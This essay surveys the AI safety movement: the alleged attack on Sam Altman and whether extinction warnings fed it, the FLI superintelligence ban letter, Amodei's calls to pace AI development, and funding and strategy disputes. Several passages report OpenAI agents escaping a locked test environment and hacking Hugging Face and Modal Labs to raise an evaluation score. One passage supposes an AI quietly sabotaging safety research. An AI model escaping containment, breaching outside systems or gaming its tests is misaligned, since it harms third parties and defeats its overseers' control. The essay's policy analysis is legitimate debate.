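Hours after the attack, Altman wrote a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he hoped would discourage the next attacker. He said the fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also called an article "incendiary", apparently referring to a critical profile in the New Yorker, but later withdrew the word and said he had had a tough day.

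Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, found the request unconvincing. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Newton also listed OpenAI's efforts to stop or weaken AI laws, and argued that people are less likely to turn violent if they think they can control the companies by voting. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but anyone can check the quotations. They make it hard to blame activists alone for the idea of extinction, because Moreno-Gama, who allegedly attacked Altman, could have found it in Altman's own writings.

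### From high stakes to violence

Jordan Schachtel, who writes on Substack, asked what moral framework permits someone who believes the threat to humanity is real to do no more than write op-eds. Other opponents had made much the same point in 2023, when they said that sincere believers would already be violent.

The challenge assumes that larger stakes make violence easier to justify. Even if one ignores every moral rule and only counts consequences, this is wrong. The value of an act aimed at preventing extinction is roughly

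(change in the chance that humanity survives) × (value of survival).

Raising the stakes makes a helpful act more valuable and a harmful act worse, but it can't turn one into the other. Suppose an attack on an executive has a 1 percent chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a 20 percent chance of increasing it by one point because politicians abandon the cause. On average, the attack would increase the risk by 0.19 points. The more someone cares about preventing extinction, the more strongly they should oppose the attack.

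Soares and Krueger gave reasons to think the first term is negative. There is little reason to think it is positive, because killing an executive would leave the company's models, staff and competitors in place. Newton, who doesn't belong to the movement, similarly wrote that a few stray bullets would not stop the spread of AI.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who used to advise the Trump White House on AI, made a better criticism than Schachtel did. He thought the certainty of extinction arguments made them prone to stir up violence. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has a great deal to lose if an attack backfires, but someone who puts it at 99 percent may feel that nothing could make things much worse and so may not be moved by that danger. Kirchner had reasoned the same way about his criminal record.

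The feeling is still a mistake, because if humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent, an act that halves it destroys half of the remaining hope. Soares, who is about as certain of the danger as anyone, thinks this hope depends on governments agreeing to stop, and he opposes violence because it would make them less willing to agree. But few despairing people will do such a careful calculation.

A fixed moral rule against killing is therefore safer than a calculation. Private individuals who become convinced that a murder would save the world are almost always wrong, whatever the subject, and the conviction is a sign that their judgement is failing. If Moreno-Gama's lawyers are right that he had acute psychosis, he could not reliably judge what an attack would achieve. One answer to Schachtel's question is that most people accept limits on what they may do for a good cause. Opponents of war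 or abortion who believe that huge numbers of people are dying overwhelmingly stick to votes, protests and op-eds.

Ball also complained that the leaders' condemnations sounded like the line "this is not financial advice", and that only this community called people like him murderers and traitors. His first complaint is about sincerity, which nobody can judge from a post, although PauseAI's moderator had warned Moreno-Gama four months before there was any bad press to avoid. The second is partly justified, because Stop AI had called other people in AI safety murderers, and language like that does more to single out a target than a high estimate of risk does. However, similar language also appears in American arguments about abortion and health insurance.

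### Whether the warnings caused the attack

Many people may make an inference even if it is a bad one, so Weiss-Blatt's claim has to be judged by evidence about people rather than by logic. The evidence for it is that Moreno-Gama's document and essays were about extinction, and that he had spent two years around people who talked about it. The evidence against it is that he was apparently becoming psychotic. Both explanations could be true. He joined PauseAI's server long before he saw a psychiatrist, so his fear of AI probably wasn't just a symptom, and his illness may have led him to act violently on a fear he shared with thousands of others. In that case, the warnings would have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he became dangerous.

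Some AI-related violence has no apparent connection to fears of human extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. After the attack on Altman, thousands of people liked Instagram comments that cheered it.

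The AI Daily Brief concluded that the real cause is economic and has very little to do with the extinction debate. This explains the Instagram comments better than it explains Moreno-Gama, who was writing about extinction. But it is a reason to doubt that calmer talk about superintelligence would end violence over AI. The newsletter also cites a 2023 review by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, of research on political violence. According to the review, experiments had made members of rival parties feel warmer towards each other but had not changed their attitudes to violence. Feelings between parties differ from predictions of doom, so this is only weak evidence that asking everyone to tone down their language, as Altman and Jenkins did, may achieve little.

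### Critch on activism by non-experts

The safety researcher Andrew Critch is on the same side as the activists but criticized safety activism by non-experts. The AI Daily Brief paraphrases him as arguing that it now adds little, since experts are already talking about the risks, and has serious downsides because it can set off violence.

The first half of this has some support. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five months later, his post reached far more people than any protest had. But when Critch wrote, the experts had been warning the public for three years, and Congress had passed no law requiring a company to pause. Activists do things that experts mostly don't, such as organising voters and visiting legislators, as Elmore was on her way to do.

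The second half assumes that the danger comes from the activists and not from the message, so that less activism would mean less danger. But a vulnerable person can hear from Geoffrey Hinton, Altman or a bestselling book that AI may kill everyone. If PauseAI closed tomorrow, he would still hear it, but he would lose the moderators who told him to stop. PauseAI argued that people with legitimate fears and no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone, and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, and also convenient for both groups. If the charges are true, access to both groups did not stop Moreno-Gama, though nobody can count the people who were stopped this way.

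### What the groups did next

After the attack, PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama's account, and Discord also banned him. A PauseAI moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, then stopped because investigators might need them. Stop AI said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Both groups were applying or restating rules they already had, and the vetting Elmore described to Goldman also predated the attack.

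Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think it was appropriate to blame the safety community. But he said that people can misread arguments about stakes this high as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

Distancing makes it harder for groups to share concerns about a person. PauseAI warned Moreno-Gama on its server, where he stayed for another four months. He also asked a worrying question on Stop AI's forum, and the group's firm answer ended its only conversation with him. PauseAI has refused to work with Stop AI since its founding, so the two had little opportunity to share what they had seen. Neither remark was a threat, and police would probably have done nothing about them, but someone who knew of both might at least have tried to talk to him. Banning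 him would not have done that, and moderators who remove everyone who mentions violence also lose track of them.

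## Letters to prohibit superintelligence and to slow AI development

In October 2025, six months before the attack on Altman's home, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a ban on superintelligence, again trying to write a demand that very different people could sign. Its 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that year had proposed no policy. Employees of the AI companies published a much milder letter in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow down.

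### A ban with two conditions

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprints FLI's demand. The signatories wanted governments to forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. The ban would start at once and have no end date, and anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to convince everyone else that it was safe.

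The first signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, and a later FLI list shows 134,015.

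The FLI ban would last as long as the one Yudkowsky asked for in TIME, but it covers much less. He wanted to stop every large training run, while FLI's signatories objected only to superintelligence and did not say how anyone would recognise one before it existed. A company could therefore keep making stronger models and claim each time that they were not superintelligent. MIRI's proposals avoid this problem by limiting chips, but signing FLI's statement did not mean agreeing to chip limits or airstrikes.

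Zvi Mowshowitz, who had considered Yudkowsky's book overconfident, signed the statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he wrote that nobody should build a superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying was very low, though not necessarily zero. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent can accept this position as easily as someone who puts it at 95 percent.

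Moderates who refused to sign are harder to identify, because few people publish their reasons for not signing something. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they didn't sign the statement to prohibit superintelligence. Amodei has since written that stopping or pausing AI would be infeasible and undesirable, which could explain why he didn't sign. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, publicly dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. His objection is partly right, since the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one. The Center for AI Safety did not distance itself from the statement, and its newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

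### Amodei on "doomerism"

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers that advised readers early on to avoid "doomerism". He used the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, and more generally for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, using off-putting language and calling for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable. Amodei named nobody in the passage, but Yudkowsky's op-ed fits the dates and the description.

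Amodei also answered the pessimists' theory. They argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that learns to complete many kinds of task will learn to seek power, eventually at humanity's expense. Amodei objected that this assumes an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal.

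Amodei accepted a weaker version of the argument. He thought that models behave in strange ways nobody intended, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and some destructive, and that it could threaten everyone once models are powerful enough. A model might conclude, for example, that it is inside a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He considered the risk real, but did not think theory alone showed it to be inevitable or even probable.

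Three critics took the "doomerism" passage as an attack on their side. Shapira discussed it on his podcast, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI. They accused Amodei of attacking a straw man about inevitability and of shifting the Overton window in the wrong direction. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay's attempt at a sensible middle ground "asymmetric bothsidesism". The critics had a point about the label, because MIRI thinks extinction is likely unless governments act, not that it is inevitable, and it reaches that view by argument. Amodei replied fairly to the argument, but only after using the word "quasi-religious".

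He wanted limited rules for the time being. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be necessary, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

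A week after the disclosure, 1,224 employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter does not mention the hack. The signatories were concerned that automating AI research could make progress so fast that people would no longer understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

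The letter would not restrict anybody. It doesn't say what should trigger a slowdown, how long one should last or what should end it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary", so people could sign without agreeing that they were needed yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter. So did Ball, who had since joined OpenAI. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

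One person compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are of all employees, whatever their job, and were calculated less than a day after the letter came out. Nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic, the company that already talked most about safety.

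The signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but promised to fight a permanent pause. Gao's and Carroll's views were close to those of the maximalists, and viemccoy's were close to those of people who oppose all restrictions.

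Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the letter clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024", but thought it was soft-pedalling. The opening says a better future is "not guaranteed", which he found an odd way to describe a disagreement between experts who see a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation and others who see 90 percent or more. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. He thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, since the public could take it to mean hacking incidents while the signatories meant machines replacing humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research gets out of control. But he thanked the organisers and called the letter progress.

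Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He considered "pace" a strong choice because it lacked the associations of "pause" or "shutdown". He was probably right about the signatures, since viemccoy and Ball could hardly have signed a call to prepare to stop. But as Soares pointed out, the milder wording meant that the employees gave officials a much calmer account of the danger than some of them gave elsewhere.

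The letter falls far short of the halt PauseAI demands and the ban on superintelligence ControlAI wants, but both groups would need what it asks for. A government can't enforce a pause or detect a forbidden training run in another country without tools that the employees say do not exist.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September probably influenced the timing of Amodei's essay and the size of its audience more than its content. Texas Public Radio credits the resignation with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown, and the essay appeared four days later. But Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and he gave two other reasons for changing his mind.

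His reasons were that AI was now speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the entire internet. He therefore wanted companies to slow down now, without waiting for another warning sign. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
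- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this might break antitrust law, so it would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He gave no end date, but thought that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supported restrictions on selling chips to China.

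Amodei still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the safety of the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers learn a great deal from today's models. Supporters of a conditional pause had argued much the same in 2023. The argument is good for laboratory research but poor for institutions, because the shared safety rules and the tracking of computing power that the FLI letter asked for did not require a model that could act on its own. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a letter saying that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down.

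The September essay can be reconciled with the one from January, in which he said he would support stronger action if stronger evidence appeared. In September he said that it had. The evidence also fits his own theory at least as well as MIRI's, because agents that sacrifice themselves to attack the program grading them show strange, persistent behaviour that nobody intended. But in January he had also criticised people for demanding extreme actions too soon, and in September he did not say that they had been right to worry about speed.

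### Support and suspicion

Altman promised the same access for evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, questioned Amodei's motives.

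Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found readings of Amodei's essay that ranged from a marketing ploy before a share sale to "nowhere near enough". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was ahead of its rivals, so a slowdown that bound everyone would help it keep its lead. But a sincere person in Amodei's position would have made the same proposal, so we can't tell from his commercial interest whether he meant it.

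In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if its leaders are sincere. The American and Chinese governments showed little interest in regulating it instead. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to protect American dominance.

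### The waiting period

Amodei answered part of Karpf's criticism at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under the proposal, the government could block a dangerous model even if the company only used it internally, which would close the gap left by the data center bill. This was a big change from January, when he had asked for limited rules.

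He also proposed what he called a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build later ones. This would slow the loop in which each AI speeds up work on the next. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated the effect of this rule in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), assuming that it applied to every improvement from January 2027. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it continued throughout, delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.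 A company could presumably keep using its previous model for research during a wait, so the delays would not simply add up.

These medians come from a simulation of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They are still far below the extra year or two that Amodei had said would make a big difference. Amodei would need his other measures, or a much longer wait, to gain the rest of that time.

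Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei was about how much time researchers need. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks "very small" and said little about other countries. Lifland thought making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down long enough without losing the lead or making a deal. He therefore wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he thought the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

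Amodei repeated that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits were great, and he believed that people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever ceased to believe this. Only Anthropic can decide whether that has happened, and in February it had withdrawn a pledge that depended on tests instead.

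In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Hassabis had already tentatively said yes to a similar question. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so a refusal would have to rest on his confidence that AI can be safe. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this confidence without explaining it. He also reported that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

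### Pause and pace

The moderates avoided the maximalists' words "pause", "stop" and "shutdown" and chose a milder one, but they adopted part of the maximalists' reasoning, including the fear that AI research could run out of control and the claim that no company can safely be the only one to slow down. Their demands also became stronger, and by November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model. But he still expected AI to keep advancing unless someone objected to a particular system, while FLI's signatories wanted superintelligence to stay forbidden until someone had shown that it was safe.

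Other moderates moved further. Until the Hugging Face hack, Mowshowitz had opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought it was premature and the tools for it were poor. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models. In October, Marketplace visited a safety organiser's picnic in a San Francisco park between the Anthropic and OpenAI offices. Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month and wants a complete stop, sat on the same blanket as a software researcher who favours better cybersecurity and an international slowdown. They disagreed about whether safety is an engineering problem, but nobody there seems to have worried about being seen with the other side.

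The 2025 signatories also came to disagree with one another. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington with Bernie Sanders, who called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon asked only for slower development and a national regulator, and he wanted to cut China off from American AI. He had signed a call to ban superintelligence, but cutting China off would make it harder to get China to join a ban.

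## What distancing cost in money, endorsements and trust

The AI safety field gets most of its money from one source. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came second with about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million. A group that can't get money from Coefficient Giving has to compete for the much smaller remainder.

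The bulletin's forecast that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 is probably too high. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in total. Half of that is going to global health charities, which leaves $1 billion for all its other causes, including AI safety.

### Who pays for the campaigns

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs, is tiny by comparison. Its 2024 revenue was $288,319, according to the tax filing cited in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, which also reports that donors had given the separate Dutch foundation about €715,000 by December 2025. Elmore had three staff and a budget of about $440,000 when she set out to raise $1 million for 2026. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to spread the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe," which most moderates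 could agree with.

SFF has also supported PauseAI US, but not reliably. Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA* that the fund's main round that year gave her group nothing, although it had earlier received several smaller grants. The group was left with enough money to last until the end of the year. When she was still working alone, individual donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each, which let her quit her job. She explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many charitable funders won't support a political organisation.

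Some donors will fund a campaign to pause AI only if they can stay anonymous. PauseAI's British branch has written rules for such gifts because they make up a large share of the money available to it. A donor might work for an AI company, or fear that the industry will retaliate against a candidate the donor also supports. Others might fund policy groups that don't want to be linked to street protests. The branch accepts anonymous gifts but regrets that the secrecy makes pausing AI look like a radical idea.

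MIRI once had the support of the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A commenter under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* recalled that people there had given MIRI millions of dollars when it was shorter of cash. MIRI was doing technical research then and had not yet begun campaigning for a halt. ControlAI has much larger ambitions than PauseAI. Its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* asks for an eighth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

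### What the largest funder has said

Elmore says that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She has since concluded that it lied to her because it wants Anthropic to win. The funder does have ties to Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

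But Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he wants speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees with a veto. His fund has helped pay for PauseAI US. So a stake in Anthropic doesn't by itself stop a donor from supporting people who want to halt its work, and Elmore offers no direct evidence that it did in her case.

Coefficient Giving has given more ordinary reasons why good projects go without its money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, turns down some of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient Giving gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It also argues that policy groups need several funders, because people judge a group partly by who pays for it. A lobbying group might therefore do better without its money. Most of its AI funding has gone to training people and producing basic knowledge,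 which leaves less for campaigns of any kind.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have a rule against maximalists. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* listed PauseAI US among its top candidates and said that, as far as its author could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly blacklisted any strategy. Someone who had investigated a grant for the funder replied that it had just backed Palisade Research, another of the author's top five. In the replies to *lukeprog's Quick takes*, posts by one of the funder's staff, a reader argued that donors are entitled to turn down work that conflicts with their values, but that a donor this important to a field should say openly which kinds of work it won't fund.

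ControlAI has been the most persistent public critic. Transformer counted more than 500 words criticizing Open Philanthropy in ControlAI's explanation of its lobbying plan, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. In an account of how it designed the plan, preserved in a copy on Longterm Wiki, ControlAI says existing plans work "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

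Gabriel Alfour, who came up with the plan, took the criticism further in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), though without naming a funder. He argued that for ten years the community had invented clever alternatives to telling the public and lawmakers about the risk of extinction. Whenever he tried to raise money, people asked why they shouldn't fund a less problematic project instead. He thinks these alternatives survive because each one is easy to defend and none upsets friends at AI companies.

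The pattern he describes probably exists, but his theory is hard to test because he can treat any project he dislikes as another example of it. ControlAI has also adapted its message to get money. Alfour says it began with short campaigns, including one against deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise". A critic called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

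### Why people who want a pause don't endorse PauseAI

Early in Donald Trump's second term, a computer science student asked on an online forum why so many people who want to slow AI down don't publicly support PauseAI. The student noted that Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute both seemed to favour a pause but weren't telling people to support the group. The student later added that it takes a researcher hardly any time to say something nice about PauseAI.

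Many of the answers were about policy. PauseAI's website had suggested requiring approval to train models with more than about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It had also suggested banning models likely to score over 86 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unless their makers could guarantee safety. One participant could train a billion-parameter model without a company's help, and pointed out that many harmless models already beat that score. Another thought the page was out of date and that PauseAI was willing to leave existing models alone. That may be right, but anyone who endorses an organisation has to be ready for questions about its website.

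Others objected to pausing now. One thought that current models could not cause extinction, and that stopping only the more responsible companies, or only the United States, would be harmful while others continued. Another predicted that if only private companies paused, secret military projects would lead the field within about three years, and no treaty could reach them. Someone replied that driving AI research underground would be wonderful, because progress depends on thousands of researchers reading one another's work.

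One participant argued that PauseAI's approach works only if alignment is hard and a frightening accident persuades governments in time. They thought this combination unlikely because an AI that wanted power would do better to sabotage safety research quietly than to hurt people. The Hugging Face hack has since served as a fairly prominent warning, which is evidence against this view, although no government has imposed a pause.

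There were also personal reasons. One moderate found Elmore unpleasant, said she unfairly accused people of conspiring with AI companies, and could imagine being much keener on another group with similar goals. A supporter who has defended PauseAI in public admitted feeling silly each time, because protests don't bring status the way research papers do.

The most openly political answer came from someone who was glad that PauseAI existed. This person argued that if an advocate says "I want a pause, but I'll negotiate", opponents will quote the first half and say that the advocate wants to bomb data centers or throw away America's lead. So advocates in the United States had mostly asked for basic reporting and transparency, which are harder to attack. They admitted that this approach has a downside, because it opens a gap between what people want and what they say they want.

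Another participant replied that a field with a single public position has failed to show politicians any other option. Advocates could say, without much harm to themselves, that a pause would be best but isn't politically possible. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano said almost exactly that in 2023, yet Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. But they said it in essays that mostly other specialists read, and a senator's staff might react differently.

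Another objection is that any campaigning organisation needs particular demands and a particular style, which will put off some people who like the general idea. One person replied that there should then be ten such organisations with slightly different goals.

### Shlegeris and Yudkowsky on who reasons better

Buck Shlegeris concedes that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies, but he thinks they have the big advantage of an audience that knows the subject. If he bluffs when talking to a company's engineers, they notice and think less of him. They can attack a weak step in his argument, and he can then look for better evidence or change his mind. When he asks for a particular safeguard, he finds out whether the company adopts it. Activists mostly talk to legislators and voters, who know little about AI and won't study it for long. He says many of the activists he knows spend nearly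 all their time on what will grab such an audience, and their thinking often becomes sloppy.

He said he hadn't settled on an overall opinion and that the argument is not a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. He also said that working inside an AI company poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now look absurd. One example was the funder's draft report on "biological anchors", which used the computing power of brains and evolution to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, with a median date of about 2050. Another was a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of several steps and got a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought people had settled on these numbers because they sounded reasonable to everyone at the same social gatherings,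 and that anyone who follows the evidence instead will look like an extremist. But he didn't think extremism was a virtue, and he mocked Roman Yampolskiy for imagining that he had proved alignment impossible.

He got two facts wrong and accepted the corrections. He had dated the biological anchors report to 2021 instead of 2020. He had also written that Carlsmith gave only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build an AI agent. Carlsmith's figure was the chance that there would be strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system, one that can plan and that understands what it would gain from having power over people.

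The person who corrected Yudkowsky about Carlsmith agreed that Carlsmith's method was flawed, but didn't think the 2050 estimate looked crazy even in hindsight. Another participant thought Yudkowsky's 2021 writing implied a median of 2040 or a little later. If his median was 2040, the disagreement was smaller than he made it sound, because the 2020 report had given about a 25 percent chance by 2040 and he would have given 50.

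Yudkowsky's defenders said he was identifying a bad way of thinking, not just a bad guess. They compared this to mathematics, where people who learn of a counterexample to a theorem go back to the proof and find a mistake that a careful reader could have spotted. A sceptic answered that anyone can call a mistake obvious after the event, so readers should give credit for correct predictions and ignore claims that the answer was obvious.

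I would add nothing to the sceptic's rule except that it applies to both men.

 

These forecasts don't address a weakness in Shlegeris's argument. One participant said that nearly all his advantages apply even more to physicists, so he may be like a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Questions about cheap safeguards get quick, expert answers partly because they are easier to answer than the question of how to stop an industry. The experts who correct him also work for AI companies. They will catch a technical mistake, but they have already decided to keep building AI, and the two wings disagree about whether to do that.

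Yudkowsky's theory fits Shlegeris badly, because Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, and nobody trying to sound reasonable would give that estimate. Two reports from one funder's circle are also weak evidence about moderates in general.

Each man blamed the other side's opinions on a defect in how its members think, which makes further argument difficult because any reply can look like another symptom. One participant defended Yudkowsky's derision as a useful signal that people shouldn't cooperate with bad ideas. Another replied that the people Yudkowsky derided worked full time on reducing AI risk, had changed their minds in public and had funded MIRI while disagreeing with it.

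### Elmore and effective altruism

Elmore had belonged to the community she quarrelled with. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, written around the end of 2025, she recalls organising effective altruists for a decade, including at Harvard. She then worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group, until her campaign for a pause forced her to quit. She mostly stopped posting on the Effective Altruism Forum after its moderators reprimanded her for being upset with its members.

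She complained that effective altruism is now about working at an AI company or wanting to. She thinks its members demand rigour from activists so that they can avoid asking whether a pause is right. She wrote that they wouldn't come to her protests and then used the small turnout to dismiss the idea. That would be a serious double standard if the same people did both, but she doesn't name anyone who did.

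A commenter thought the evidence of hostility was mixed. Elmore's posts about AI had averaged well above zero in the Forum's voting, and PauseAI US had ranked very well in the Forum's donation election the year before, though not quite well enough to win money. Elmore replied that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, and that the opposition comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

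She caused some of the distance herself. She told her readers that she knew their arguments and that they were just wrong. When one of them said this was driving away potential supporters, she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. An ally then told her that the man had worked with one of her staff on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying, and that she should consider hiring people like him.

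Another reader had blamed PauseAI for a protester who called a conference speaker a murderer, then learned that the protester came from Stop AI. Elmore had thrown out Stop AI's founders, but her group was still blamed for Stop AI's actions.

One commenter recalled with regret that effective altruism in 2019 had more enthusiastic volunteers than it could find work for, and thought something like PauseAI should have been the answer. It is unclear how many of those volunteers would have come to a protest, but a movement that pays for research and policy jobs has little to offer people who can't get one.

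### What moderates got in return

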